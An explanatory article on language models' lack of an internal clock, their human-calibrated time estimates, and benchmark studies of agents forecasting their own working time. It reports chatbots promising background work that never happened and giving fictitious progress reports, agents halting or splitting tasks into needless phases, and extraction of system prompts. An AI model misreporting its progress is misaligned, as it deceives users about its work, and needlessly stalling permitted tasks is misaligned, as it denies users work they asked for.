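# Language models' lack of an internal clock and the human time expressions they inherit

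## What does a language model have instead of a clock?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict a very large body of mostly human writing (pretraining), then train it further to act as an assistant (post-training). The assistant talks about time much as the people in that writing do. For example, when a user asks it to plan a new software feature, it may lay out phases that add up to three or four weeks, but then it may finish all of them in minutes when the user tells it to go ahead.

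An estimate of three or four weeks might be about right for human programmers, but nothing in the assistant corrects the figure, because nothing in a text-based model measures time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *AgentTime*, a benchmark of how well AI systems manage their own running time, that a language model has no internal clock and can only infer the time from the text it receives.

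### One turn of a chat

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. When a user sends a message, software converts the text into a row of tokens, each represented by an integer that identifies an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model takes the whole row as input and computes the probability that each entry in the vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the row, and runs the model again on the longer row. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, Bolin (2026) calls the span from the user's message to the finished reply a turn.

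A language model computes nothing between turns. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) calls this the standby state. The active state runs from the arrival of input to the last token of the reply. A person waiting for an answer can tell that time has passed because they get hungry or see that it has grown dark. A model on standby runs no process that could count the minutes. The server may log them, but the log doesn't affect the model unless someone copies it into the model's input.

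When the user writes again, the model works from the whole conversation, with the new message at the end. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on the Claude models, describes the service as stateless, which means the developer sends the full history with every request. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers keep the history instead. A model's context is all the text it has available when it produces its next token.

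In the guide's sample requests, each message has a field for the role (user or assistant) and one for the content, but none for the time. Developers can also write the assistant's earlier replies themselves. So a conversation that took place over a month and one that a developer made up in a minute can reach the model as identical text, in which case the model can't tell them apart.

### Order without duration

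A language model does have a record of the order of its tokens. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process the tokens of the context in parallel, so each token needs a label for its position. Position encodings supply that label. In the common rotary type, the effect of position on how the model relates two tokens depends on how many tokens lie between them. Wang and colleagues suggest that such encodings create an implicit sense of sequence, on which some handling of time could build. But the encodings provide only sequence, and *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a token's position from elapsed time on a clock.

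Suppose a reply ends at position 500. Whether the user answers after two seconds or eight hours, the next message starts at position 501, or slightly later to leave room for the tokens that mark whose turn it is.

The same holds inside a reply. At each step the model computes

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ),

the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far. Seconds do not appear in the expression. If a busy server stalls for half a minute in the middle of a sentence, the next step receives the same input it would have received without the stall.

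*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who books a medical check-up for 6 May through an assistant. The conversation includes notes about fasting beforehand and resting early. On 5 June she returns to the same conversation and asks how to plan her evening. The stored text has not changed since 5 May, when the right answer would have been about fasting, but the appointment is now past and the text does not show whether she went.

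### From tokens to seconds

A model has tokens, then, and no seconds. Could it convert one into the other? Wang and colleagues call the count of tokens token time and ordinary physical time wall-clock time, and they relate the two by a rate:

T_wall = T_tok × V

The duration, T_wall, is the number of tokens, T_tok, multiplied by the number of seconds per token, V. This relation applies separately to the model's output and the user's input, each with its own V.

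A model that generates output at 100 tokens a second has a V of 0.01 seconds per token, so a reply of 2,000 tokens takes 20 seconds. At 25 tokens a second, V is 0.04 and the same reply takes 80 seconds. The speed stays fairly steady while one machine produces one reply, so twice as many tokens take about twice as long. A model that had the right value of V and a good count of its own tokens could therefore estimate how long it had been writing.

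V depends on how the model is run, and the text contains no record of it. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service with network delay, and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card running a compressed version of the model. Some providers now also sell the same model at several speeds, so even a model that had learned its usual V in training could be wrong about its current V.

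Comparing how long two replies took doesn't require knowing the speed at which they were written. If the same model wrote both at the same speed, the longer one took longer. Wang and colleagues tested this on 300 pairs of replies of clearly different length. They told six openly available models that the same system had written both replies at constant speed, and asked which had taken more time. The models chose correctly in 67% to 92% of cases. When the researchers also gave the token counts, accuracy rose to between 93% and 100%, which suggests that part of the difficulty lay in judging length. It seems safer to conclude that models can apply the rule "more text, more time" to text laid out before them than to infer, as Wang and colleagues do, that models can perceive the passage of time. The researchers never asked a model for a number of seconds, or about a reply it had just written itself.

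The conversion fails for the user's side of the conversation. An eight-hour gap between messages adds no tokens, so any rate converts it to zero seconds. One could instead assign the whole gap to the message that ends it. If that message is ten tokens long, V is 2,880 seconds per token. If a user pastes in a 2,000-token document within two seconds, V is 0.001. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly three million, and the text may not show which one applies.

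Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) faced a similar divide when they built artificial conversations to test time-awareness in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*. They could estimate most of the delays between messages from word counts, using typical speeds for reading, writing and generation. Word counts could not be used to estimate the pause before the user's last message, so they set it by hand as small, medium or large for the situation. They call the default failure to account for such pauses temporal blindness.

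### Agents and their harnesses

Much of what people now ask of language models takes more than a single reply. An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it uses tools, such as a command line or a web search, and reads their results. The software that runs this loop is called the harness. As Bolin describes it, the harness sends the context to the model, which produces either a final message or a request for a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, appends the result to the context and runs the model again. One turn can contain hundreds of these rounds.

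The loop adds another kind of gap, because the model is idle while a tool runs, just as it is between a user's messages. A set of software tests may return the line "all tests passed" whether it took two seconds or two hours.

Long tasks also make the token count an unreliable measure of time. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, and when a conversation nears a set threshold, the Codex harness replaces the history with a shorter substitute. The context is then shorter than it was an hour earlier, so an agent that used its length to estimate elapsed time would lower its estimate even though more time had passed.

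### What reaches the model and what does not

Garikaparthi sorts time information into what a model can have while it generates and what it lacks. With some additions for agents, the available part looks like this:

- **Human durations**, from training. The text of pretraining is full of statements about how long it takes people to write a report, recover from flu or renovate a kitchen.
- **A date or time in the system prompt**, the text a provider places ahead of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps supply the current date this way at the start of every conversation, and developers who connect to the models directly do not get it. In Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) the date and time are a blank for software to fill in.
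- **Timestamps on messages**, if the harness adds them. Cheng and colleagues put the time, to the second, at the head of every message. The model can then find the length of a pause by subtracting one stamp from the next.
- **Tool output.** An agent with a command line can ask the computer for the time, and may come across dates in files and logs. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko note that Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can both call tools that read the clock. For question-and-answer tasks that came without tools, they supplied a clock specially.

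Unless someone supplies this information, a model has no measure of its own generation speed, the time it has spent on the current reply, the time since its last message, or the time a tool took to run. An agent would need these figures to detect that it had already finished its four-week plan.

Most of this depends on the harness, and harnesses change. In Bolin's example from January 2026, the note Codex gave its model about its surroundings listed the working folder and the type of command line, but not the date. A code change on 26 February added the local date and time zone. In June, OpenAI merged code that can insert the current time into the conversation at intervals and give the model a clock to check. *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* (2026) describes that feature as still in alpha and off by default at the end of August.

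A model can also receive time information in a form other than text. Siavoshian and colleagues fed elapsed seconds into a model's internal computation as a number, though the number still came from an outside clock. Models that process sound in time slices are a different case, because each slice stands for a fixed length of time.

### Norms with a duration in them

Human writing contains facts about how long things take, and it is also full of advice and rules that depend on time, such as waiting a day before reminding someone, sleeping on a big decision, taking a break after a long stretch of work, and not phoning late at night. These are time-indexed norms, which are rules or values whose application depends on a duration, a deadline or a time of day. The durations in these norms are human-calibrated, meaning that they suit people.

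An agent that works far faster than a person may have reason to change some of these durations and keep others. The day's wait before a reminder gives the recipient time to answer, and a person needs just as long to answer a machine. A break after a long stretch of work lets the worker recover from fatigue, and it is hard to see what would correspond to fatigue in a model. Rescaling means converting a norm's duration to suit the agent's own speed where the norm's purpose calls for it. Textual mimicry means repeating the durations people write in similar situations without adjusting them to the model's speed.

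Mimicry and rescaling can be impossible to tell apart from a single sentence. A model that writes "give it a day" may have reproduced a familiar phrase, or it may have arrived at the right interval for the person it is addressing. Even an agent with the right interval cannot keep to it without some outside sign that the day has passed. The question is whether mimicry or rescaling better describes how models handle norms about when to wait, hurry, rest and remind.

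## Why does a model say "give me a day"?

When one person asks another for a sizeable piece of work, the reply often includes a time estimate, such as "Sure, give me a day." In pretraining, a model learns to predict such text one token at a time. If a training text runs "Can you fix the import script? Sure, give me a" and the next word is "day", training raises the probability of "day" in that position. Over many similar exchanges, the model's probabilities come to follow what people wrote, so "an hour" becomes likely for a small fix and "three weeks" for a new product feature. Training measures only how well the model predicts the human text, so the time the model itself would need to fix the script has no effect.

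Monperrus, a software-engineering researcher who calls the resulting error anthropocentric time bias, lists some likely sources of these durations, all written by people about people: blog posts about two-week projects, estimates in issue trackers, design documents and software-engineering textbooks. Stark (2026) offers much the same explanation as a theory in *Quick Tip*, a post about working with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Claude also advises users to take a break or go to bed, and this advice could have the same origin.

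Post-training then teaches the model to answer as a helpful assistant, a role whose closest human equivalent is a colleague. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, uses the metaphor of a "conscientious employee", and one of its sample answers opens with "I'll get right on it!" The assistant then sets out a plan in the same reply and asks for approval, so the opening does no harm. But a human employee who writes "I'll get right on it" usually leaves the conversation and goes to work, and a model trained to sound like a good employee can easily write as if it were about to do the same.

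Chat training does not necessarily correct this habit. A person or another model can grade a reply as soon as it is complete, so a promise to deliver a spreadsheet tomorrow may look cooperative and be graded before anyone could check whether the spreadsheet arrives. Training on tasks with a checkable result is stricter, because the model would lose its reward if the spreadsheet were missing, but the check still might not compare the model's stated duration with the time the task took.

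The pretraining objective, the mostly human training text and the missing clock are all established. The claim that together they produce a particular "give me a day" is a good inference. A direct test would train two copies of a model on text that differed only in its durations, but neither Monperrus nor Stark reports such a test.

Models' own explanations don't help much. In *Implementation timeline accuracy*, a forum thread about Replit's software-building agent, a user responded to an inflated estimate by reminding the agent that it was an AI developer. The agent agreed and said, "I was estimating for a human developer," but the user had just suggested that explanation. The agent then gave a new estimate in minutes and finished in half that time.

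A participant in *Simulations and GPT lies about its capabilities and wastes weeks with promises*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, offers a competing explanation. The participant points out that ChatGPT could run Python code for up to 60 seconds, during which a request to wait made sense, and suggests that training with such tools taught the model to announce a wait even when it had no suitable tool to call. This could explain why the model announces a wait, but it doesn't explain the lengths well, since ChatGPT asked for 10 to 20 days in the same thread and the tool stops after a minute. Perhaps the model learned to announce waits partly from tools and learned the lengths from human text.

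### Four uses of one phrase

"Give me a day" can be a forecast that the work will take about a day. A model's forecast can be wrong by some factor, which anyone can measure by timing the model as it does the work.

"Give me a day" can also be a promise to deliver the work later. An ordinary chat model stops computing when its reply ends, so it cannot keep that promise. "Give me five minutes" would be just as false, and giving the model a better sense of its own speed would not help.

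A chat model may also ask for permission to go away and work. A person who asks for this wants to leave the conversation for a while. If the user replies, "Of course, take your time," the permission is useless to the model, but the reply starts a new turn in which the model could do the job. If the model only says thank you, the turn ends and the user starts waiting again.

Finally, the phrase can simply mean "a while", just as people who say "give me a second" rarely mean one second. In a model's reply, this vague use is harmless right before a tool call, because the work follows in the same turn. At the end of a reply, however, the phrase suggests that the model is still working. A user who takes "a day" literally may also plan around it, even though nobody estimated how long the work would take.

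A single reply can mix these uses, and the user may not notice which one they have relied on.

### Promises with no work behind them

In 2026 an editor at the technology site TechRadar gave ChatGPT nine photographs of printed tables, with about 250 entries on Britain's early Brazilian jiu-jitsu black belts, and asked for a spreadsheet. According to TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this*, ChatGPT recommended that it transcribe the tables itself, in stages, and said its next message would contain a download link. When the editor asked an hour later how much longer it would take, ChatGPT replied, "About 2–3 hours." By the next day it had still delivered nothing, and when he questioned it, ChatGPT said that it could not work in the background once a turn had ended.

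No work was under way when ChatGPT gave the "2–3 hours", although it was phrased as a forecast. Even in its confession, ChatGPT wrongly told the editor that his question about the time had "paused the build". There was no build to pause, and his question had started the model computing again. He eventually got his data by having ChatGPT transcribe one page per reply.

Users had been reporting the same thing since at least October 2024. The forum thread about simulations begins with a subscriber who wanted to compare two versions of a fluid dynamics equation. GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, offered to run simulations that would take 10 to 20 days. It gave progress updates and preliminary conclusions, spent more than a week supposedly double-checking, and admitted after nearly a month that it could not do the work. When the subscriber continued the conversation, it offered another ten-day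 analysis.

Another user in the thread asked for website text on 22 October 2024. According to the timeline they posted, ChatGPT estimated 24 to 48 hours on 24 October and missed deadlines on the 26th and the 29th. ChatGPT wrote that timeline at the user's request, so the exact dates may be wrong. When the user demanded whatever was ready, ChatGPT sent two paragraphs that reworded the information they had supplied.

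A third user waited about a month for ChatGPT to produce a radio play and paid for an extra month's subscription to see how it would end. ChatGPT kept promising to report back but never did so unprompted, so the user began sending it a single letter, comma or full stop at regular intervals. Each one brought a new report, because a model computes only when a message arrives. The reported progress was fictitious, and the download links that eventually came did not work.

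In the thread *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, a programmer who signs as Andrew reported that GPT-4o kept telling him it would return with finished code. One user advised him to write that a few hours had passed and that he was ready to see the work, a method that had worked for that user. The message can be sent immediately, because a model without timestamps can't detect how much time has passed. The method is unreliable, though, and someone else who tried it for two days received only more promises. Another participant, who relies on ChatGPT because of attention and memory problems, reported realizing weeks later that a promised piece of work had never come.

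Forum threads collect the worst experiences and can't show how common they are, but OpenAI has acknowledged the behaviour. The deception section of its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report on GPT-5.2, covers "claiming to do work in the background when no work was occurring". Although the report classes this as deception, the explanation above doesn't require a plan to mislead, since a promise to return is something a helpful colleague would be likely to write.

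### An instruction and a scheduler

ChatGPT's system prompt appears to explicitly ban such promises. elifuzz, an online collection of extracted prompts, lists a copy for GPT-5.2 Thinking under 1 March 2026. That copy describes the model as "incapable of performing work asynchronously" and forbids it to tell users to "sit tight" or wait, or to estimate how long future work will take. The model must do the task in its current response, and should give a partial result rather than promise a full one later. Copies of GPT-5's prompt from August 2025 contain the same ban in almost the same words.

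The wording is public only through extraction, in which users get a model to repeat the instructions in its context. When a supposed GPT-5 prompt spread online, Çıtak (2025), in *Reddit post claims GPT-5 system prompt leak*, reported that OpenAI had not confirmed it. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should keep the text of system messages private by default, so the company's silence is weak evidence either way. A model pressed for its prompt could invent one, but it would be unlikely to invent the same passage for different users more than six months apart. The ban is therefore probably real, though if it was in force when TechRadar's editor waited for his spreadsheet, it did not prevent that incident.

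In ordinary chat, it makes sense to ban the time estimate along with the promise to work later, because no estimate can be right when no work will happen after the reply. But if a program waits and then runs the model again, some of the same sentences become true.

OpenAI added such a program in January 2025. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT reveals the system prompt for ChatGPT Tasks*, got ChatGPT to print its instructions for the new scheduled tasks. To set a reminder, the model calls a tool named automations and supplies a title, a prompt and a schedule. For "in 15 minutes", it can pass on an offset of 15 minutes and software works out the start time, so the model doesn't need to know what time it is.

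The model is instructed to write the stored prompt as if it were a message from the user, and ChatGPT runs that prompt at the scheduled time. The scheduler therefore automatically supplies the message that starts the next turn, which the radio-play user did by hand with commas.

The instructions also tell the model not to speak of tasks as a feature separate from itself, and to use sentences such as "I'll notify you in 25 minutes". The model can keep that promise only if it has the tool and the scheduler accepts the task and runs it on time. If the tool returns an error, the model must explain the error and must not claim success. When Willison tried the feature, his reminder arrived by email.

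With a scheduler, a model can keep a promise to notify the user or run a search tomorrow morning. A scheduler alone would not make "I'll spend the next 25 minutes on this" true, because the model is still idle until the scheduled time. The extracted GPT-5.2 prompt includes the instruction "Never promise to do background work unless calling the automations tool."

### Weeks quoted, minutes used

Unlike a model in ordinary chat, a coding agent can keep working within one turn. When it quotes three weeks and the user tells it to go ahead, it does complete the work, but its time estimate is wrong.

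The best-known examples vary in quality. Monperrus describes Claude Code estimating three to four weeks for a plan that it then completes in eleven minutes. He presents this as the kind of thing that happens constantly, but gives no record of a particular session. He also relays Eivind Kjosbakken's account, from August 2026, of a chatbot feature that took a day after Claude had estimated three to four weeks. In a post of 14 May 2026, Stark gives a first-hand account of phases that Claude expects to take 6 to 8 hours and finishes in about 10 minutes. He says this happens "time and time again", and seems to be giving typical figures from memory. *Claude Code in a Crunch* (subaud, 2026) gives a smaller case from April, in which Claude estimated 30 minutes for a task that took 90 seconds.

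Counting a working week as five days or 40 hours, the overestimates come out as follows:

| Case | Quoted | Taken | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monperrus, illustration | 3–4 weeks | 11 minutes | about 650 to 870 times |
| Stark | 6–8 hours | about 10 minutes | about 36 to 48 times |
| subaud | 30 minutes | 90 seconds | 20 times |
| Kjosbakken, reported by Monperrus | 3–4 weeks | 1 day | 15 to 20 times |

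The spread is too wide for any single conversion factor to turn the agent's estimates into real times. People also tend to post the estimates they find funny, and Garikaparthi found a smaller overshoot, of four to seven times, in controlled measurements.

When a model overestimates how long it will take to do a task, its estimate may still be right for people. Fortune (2026) reports that the developer Jared Sumner used Claude to rewrite Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in a different programming language in six days. Boris Cherny of Anthropic estimated that the same job would take a team of human engineers roughly a year, though no team has tested this. If Claude had given the same estimate before starting, it might have been fair for a human team, but the user wanted to know how long Claude would take.

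Anthropic seems to have tried to stop Claude Code from giving time estimates. It does not publish Claude Code's system prompt, but *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) explains that parts of it are visible while the program runs. One copy, in *Claude Code System Prompt*, has a passage headed "Planning without timelines" that calls for concrete steps and rules out phrases like "this will take 2-3 weeks". Another, in ironblue's *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, from early 2026, tells the model to avoid time estimates. Stark and subaud complained about estimates in April and May 2026, so either their versions lacked the instruction or Claude Code gave estimates despite it.

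Monperrus similarly suggests asking for estimates in files touched, tool calls or tokens, because he thinks avoiding human time units works better than having a model try to correct for them.

### What a false price costs

If an agent's wrong estimate only sat in a planning document, the user could ignore it. Monperrus argues that the agent also acts on it. Deciding whether to continue means comparing the work that remains with the time available. Let E be the time the remaining work would really take, k the factor by which the agent overestimates it, and B the time the agent thinks it has. The agent stops when

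k × E > B.

If k is 40, roughly as in Stark's case, and B is one eight-hour day, the agent would turn down any task that really takes more than 12 minutes.

According to Monperrus, one result is that agents split work into needless phases. A human team divides a month's work into stages because people get tired and go home. An agent that copies this division gains nothing from the breaks and may lose track of the context at each one.

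The breaks also produce unneeded requests to continue. In Monperrus's example, the agent finishes the first phase in four minutes, describes the second as a substantial effort of one to two weeks, and asks whether to proceed. The second phase would have taken 90 seconds, but if the user has gone to bed, the agent may sit idle for eight hours before starting it. The user may also believe the estimate and approve only the next phase, so the agent has to ask again later.

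Models estimate small jobs in hours and large ones in weeks, so the error most discourages large tasks, where an agent's speed would save people the most time. An agent may judge that fully restructuring the code is out of scope for the session and patch one spot instead. The prompt in ironblue's copy seems to address this with the instruction to "defer to user judgement about whether a task is too large to attempt".

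The argument is plausible, but Monperrus doesn't report how often any of this happens, and the behaviour can have other causes. An agent may split work into phases to give a human reviewer smaller pieces to check. It may also reasonably ask before a large change because the change is risky or because it is unsure what the user wants. To show that the estimate itself makes an agent stop, one would have to change only the estimate.

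Stark's remedy comes close to such a test. Before leaving on an errand of about half an hour, he told Claude to keep working until at least 11:10, to check the server's clock after each block of work, and to define more work if there was time left. Claude ran for 39 minutes and completed eight blocks, and Stark writes that this was the first time it had kept working. But he had also told it not to stop or ask questions, and that instruction alone might have kept it working.

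An inflated time estimate can also make an agent hurry unnecessarily. subaud found that Claude's behaviour changed when a user mentioned a deadline, such as a demo the next morning. If Claude expects an hour's work to take a week, it can't tell that it has plenty of time to finish before the demo.

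## Whose working speed do a model's time estimates reflect?

Researchers have asked models to estimate how long a task will take and then timed them on it. The results don't fit well with the idea that models simply repeat the durations people write, or with the idea that they know their own speed. A model that repeated human durations would give the time a person needs, no matter who was going to do the work, while the estimate of a model that knew its own speed would match its measured time.

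### Tasks that take seconds

Garikaparthi gave four models 68 tasks that each needed a single reply. The easiest was to write a program that prints "hello world", and one of the hardest was to write a regex engine, which finds patterns in text. Others involved summaries, logic puzzles and creative writing. Before each task he asked, "How long will it take you to complete this task?" and requested an answer in seconds. He then measured the time from sending the request to the end of the reply, which ranged from 1 to 90 seconds.

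GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times too long, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. Both models tended to give longer estimates for longer tasks, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.35. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, showed no significant correlation, and their estimates were typically too short. OLMo3-7B's estimates were 1.8 times the real time for easy tasks and 0.39 times the real time for very hard ones. A model that gave roughly the same estimate for every task would produce this pattern.

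Garikaparthi describes the larger models' estimates as human-scale, but they are too short to be simply the time a person would need. An estimate six times too long for a 90-second task is nine minutes, and few programmers could write a regex engine in that time. The request for an answer in seconds may have lowered the estimates.

A second experiment tested only the ability to tell which of two tasks would take longer. Random pairs were too easy, because rules of thumb such as "code takes longer than a summary" usually gave the right answer. Garikaparthi therefore picked 26 difficult pairs. In 11 of them, the task labelled harder ran faster. For example, a coding task labelled hard took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle labelled medium took 10.1. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of these 11 pairs, which suggests that it judged running time by how hard the task looked.

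The evidence for this is thin. A model that guessed at random would do as badly as GPT-5 about 3% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four such models would do so is about 12%. The other three models in the test got 5 or 6 pairs right. The models are also old by now, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5 from 2025. Garikaparthi also tried six longer jobs, such as building a landing page or refactoring old code, in which the model could use tools. The estimates for these were off by a factor of five to ten.

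### An hour and a half for everything

*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a post from August 2026, covers newer models on much longer tasks. It describes an early stage of the AgentTime project. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko later included several of the post's experiments in their paper as preliminary studies. The first of these used ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The agent can run the original but has no internet access.

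The agent had to give an honest guess of how many minutes the job would take in its first line of output, and then do the job. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, guessed 99 minutes on average and took 85. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, guessed 72 and took 17.5. Both models tended to guess roughly an hour and a half regardless of the program, and Opus 4.8 happened to be slow enough for that guess to come out right. As a result, 64% of its guesses were within a factor of 1.5 of the real time, against 1% for GPT-5.5. On the programs Opus 4.8 finished in under 25 minutes, it overestimated by about as much as GPT-5.5 did on the same programs.

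The researchers needed a measure that would separate the average error from the model's response to the length of the task. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the estimates and the real times:

log T̂ = α + β log T + ε

Here T̂ is the estimate, T is the time the task took, α is a constant and ε is the error left over for each task. The slope β is the compression exponent. Leaving out ε, the estimate is proportional to T^β. If β is 1, a task that takes ten times as long gets an estimate ten times as long, and if β is 0, every task gets the same estimate. Opus 4.8 had a β of 0.24, so a program that took it ten times as long got an estimate only about 1.7 times as long (10^0.24 ≈ 1.7). For GPT-5.5, with a β of 0.19, the factor is about 1.5.

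Suppose a model with a β of 0.24 estimates one hour for a job that takes it 10 minutes. It would then estimate 104 minutes for a job that takes it 100 minutes. The first estimate is six times too long and the second is almost right, but the estimate less than doubles when the real time increases tenfold. A β of 1 doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because a model that always estimated double the real time would also have a β of 1.

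A low β can be partly due to chance. T is the length of a single run, and an agent may take longer on one attempt than on the next for reasons no forecast could predict. This random variation lowers β most when the tasks are similar in size, and GPT-5.5's runs ranged only from 5 to 38 minutes.

To forecast its own working time, a model also has to predict when it will stop. In the next experiment, the researchers asked for the forecast in a separate session so that it could not influence the work. GPT-5.6 Sol usually stopped after about 30 minutes, almost regardless of the program, while Claude Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes. Opus 5 scored 96.8% and Sol scored 82%. The models made some forecasts from the task description alone, some with the documentation as well, and others with a sandbox where they could try things out. The extra information didn't consistently improve the forecasts,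 and it made Sol's forecasts longer. This makes some sense, because the documentation shows how much there is to build, whereas Sol's running time depended largely on its tendency to stop after half an hour.

### From exam questions to research projects

The AgentTime suite covers a much wider range of work. In August it had 235 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including exam questions, web research, document editing and software projects. Fable 5 overestimated its time by a factor of 3 and Sol by a factor of 7. Failed runs could distort these figures, because a forecast looks too long when the agent gives up early. But the overestimates were no smaller among runs that scored at least 95%. The error was worst on short tasks, and some forecasts for multi-hour tasks were about right.

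For their October paper, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko collected new forecasts on a revised list of 222 tasks. They kept Sol and added two newer models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | August, all runs | August, successful runs | October, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable (5 in August, 5.1 in October) | 3 times too long | 3.1 times (124 tasks) | 1.3 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 times too long | 9.9 times (136 tasks) | about 3 times |
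| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 1.4 times |

In October, all three models had a median forecast of 15 minutes. The median running time was 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol.

The table gives no clear sign that the newer version of Fable forecasts its working time better than the older one. Fable's overestimate fell between the two versions, but Sol's fell by about the same proportion, from 7 times to about 3, and Sol was the same model in both studies. Something about the test must have changed, possibly the mix of tasks. The number of exam questions fell from 78 to 52, and short tasks had produced the largest errors in August.

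The compression exponents were also much higher in October, at 0.89 for Fable 5.1 and Sol and 1.12 for Astra, so these models' estimates grew roughly in proportion to the real times. The range of tasks probably helped too, because it is easier to tell an exam question from a research project than to tell two ProgramBench programs apart.

The average overestimate makes a model's individual forecasts look more accurate than they are, because estimates that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also calculated the typical error in either direction, which was a factor of 2.6 for Fable 5.1, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol. If Fable 5.1 estimates 30 minutes, a user might reasonably expect to wait anywhere from about 12 to 80 minutes.

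Fable and Sol gave much the same forecasts in Codex as in Claude Code, which also suggests that the forecasts don't come from knowledge of the model's own working pace. The researchers found that GPT models took about 2.5 times as many steps in Claude Code, so if Sol's forecasts had been based on how it works in each harness, they should probably have differed.

### "You", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional"

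Comparing estimates with running times can show how wrong a model is, but it gives little indication of where the estimates come from. The most informative experiment in *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* varied only the words naming who would do the task. In 4,100 fresh sessions, the researchers asked Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". The models answered from the text alone, without tools. Each question had its own session, so a model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

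Fable's estimates for a human professional were about four times longer than its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer. Both models' estimates for themselves were slightly shorter than their estimates for "a frontier AI agent". A model that quoted human durations would give the same answer to all three questions. Rewording the questions without changing their meaning had much smaller effects. Replacing "complete" with "finish" shifted the estimates by about 10%, and replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" shifted them by about 3%.

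The models therefore do take into account who is doing the work, and yet their estimates for themselves are still too long. Putting this together with the August overestimates gives the following:

- **Fable:** the human estimate is 4 times its own estimate, which is 3 times its real running time. The human estimate is therefore about 12 times the real running time.
- **Sol:** the human estimate is 3 times its own estimate, which is 7 times its real running time. That makes about 21 times.

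If Fable had used its estimate of a human's working time for itself, it would have overestimated by a factor of 12. It actually overestimated by a factor of 3. For Sol, the corresponding factors were 21 and 7. Each model estimated less time for itself than for a human, but did not lower the estimate enough. These factors are rough because they combine averages from two experiments, one of which ran outside the agents' usual harnesses.

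The discount grows with the size of the task. On short tasks, neither model's estimates gave it any advantage over a person, but on the largest ones the advantage was about tenfold. This fits the August forecasts, which were furthest off on short tasks and closest on long ones. The models may still be quoting human durations for short tasks. The answer format could also explain the errors on those tasks, because the forecasting prompt called for a number of minutes, and a model that answers "1" for a 20-second task has overestimated by a factor of three.

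The most extreme example is LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua. Fable estimated that rebuilding it would take a human 240,000 minutes and itself 480, while Sol estimated 250,000 and 240. Both human figures come to about two years of 40-hour weeks. The models' figures for themselves are exactly eight and four hours, a full working day and half of one. This is only one task, but the models seem to have allowed for an enormous difference in speed and still rounded their own times to units of the human working day.

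On OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop programs through the screen, both models estimated that a human expert would finish sooner than the models themselves would. The discount is therefore not a fixed rule that AI is faster. Agents have long been slow and clumsy at such work, so the estimates may partly reflect learned information about what AI is good at.

A partial discount could come from training text, which contains many statements about how fast AI systems work as well as how long people say their own work takes. A model could combine the two without any information about its own speed. Most of this text was written before the model existed, so it describes older AI systems. Combining these sources would explain why the estimates for "you" and for "a frontier AI agent" are so close, but no one has tested this directly. The models' explanations of their estimates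 are only weak evidence. When estimating for human professionals, the models sometimes named the person who had originally done the work, whereas for themselves they listed the technical steps and never mentioned being an AI.

The wording experiment may also explain why people who use coding agents report much larger errors, such as an estimate of weeks for a job that takes minutes. The researchers explicitly asked about "you", but a request for a project plan usually doesn't say who will do the work, so a model may give the estimate for a human team. For a job the size of LuaJIT, that estimate was 500 to 1,000 times the model's estimate for itself. This explanation is a guess, since the researchers did not measure the estimates that agents include in their plans without being asked.

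### Are the human figures right?

The factors of 12 and 21 depend on the models' estimates of how fast people work, which could also be wrong. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) developed a statistical method that uses which AI models succeed at a task to infer how long the task takes people. For comparison, they asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate human times from the task descriptions. The prompt included reference durations to set the scale, so the models had more help than in the wording experiment.

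One test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that annotators sorted into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. The models' estimates covered too narrow a range and did not separate the longer bands well. The ProgramBench forecasts were similarly compressed, although in this test the models were estimating someone else's time. The other test used Cybench, a set of security puzzles from hacking competitions. The models ranked the puzzles in roughly the right order, but their estimates were consistently too long. Liu and colleagues' own method produced estimates within a factor of two of the recorded time for 92% of the Cybench tasks.

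If Fable and Sol also exaggerate human durations, part of the error in their self-estimates comes from the human durations they start with and would remain even if they discounted correctly for their own speed. Cybench may make the exaggeration look worse than it is, because it records how long the first successful solver took, and an ordinary professional would usually need longer. However, people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy, so a model that had only copied people's forecasts would presumably give human durations that were too short rather than too long.

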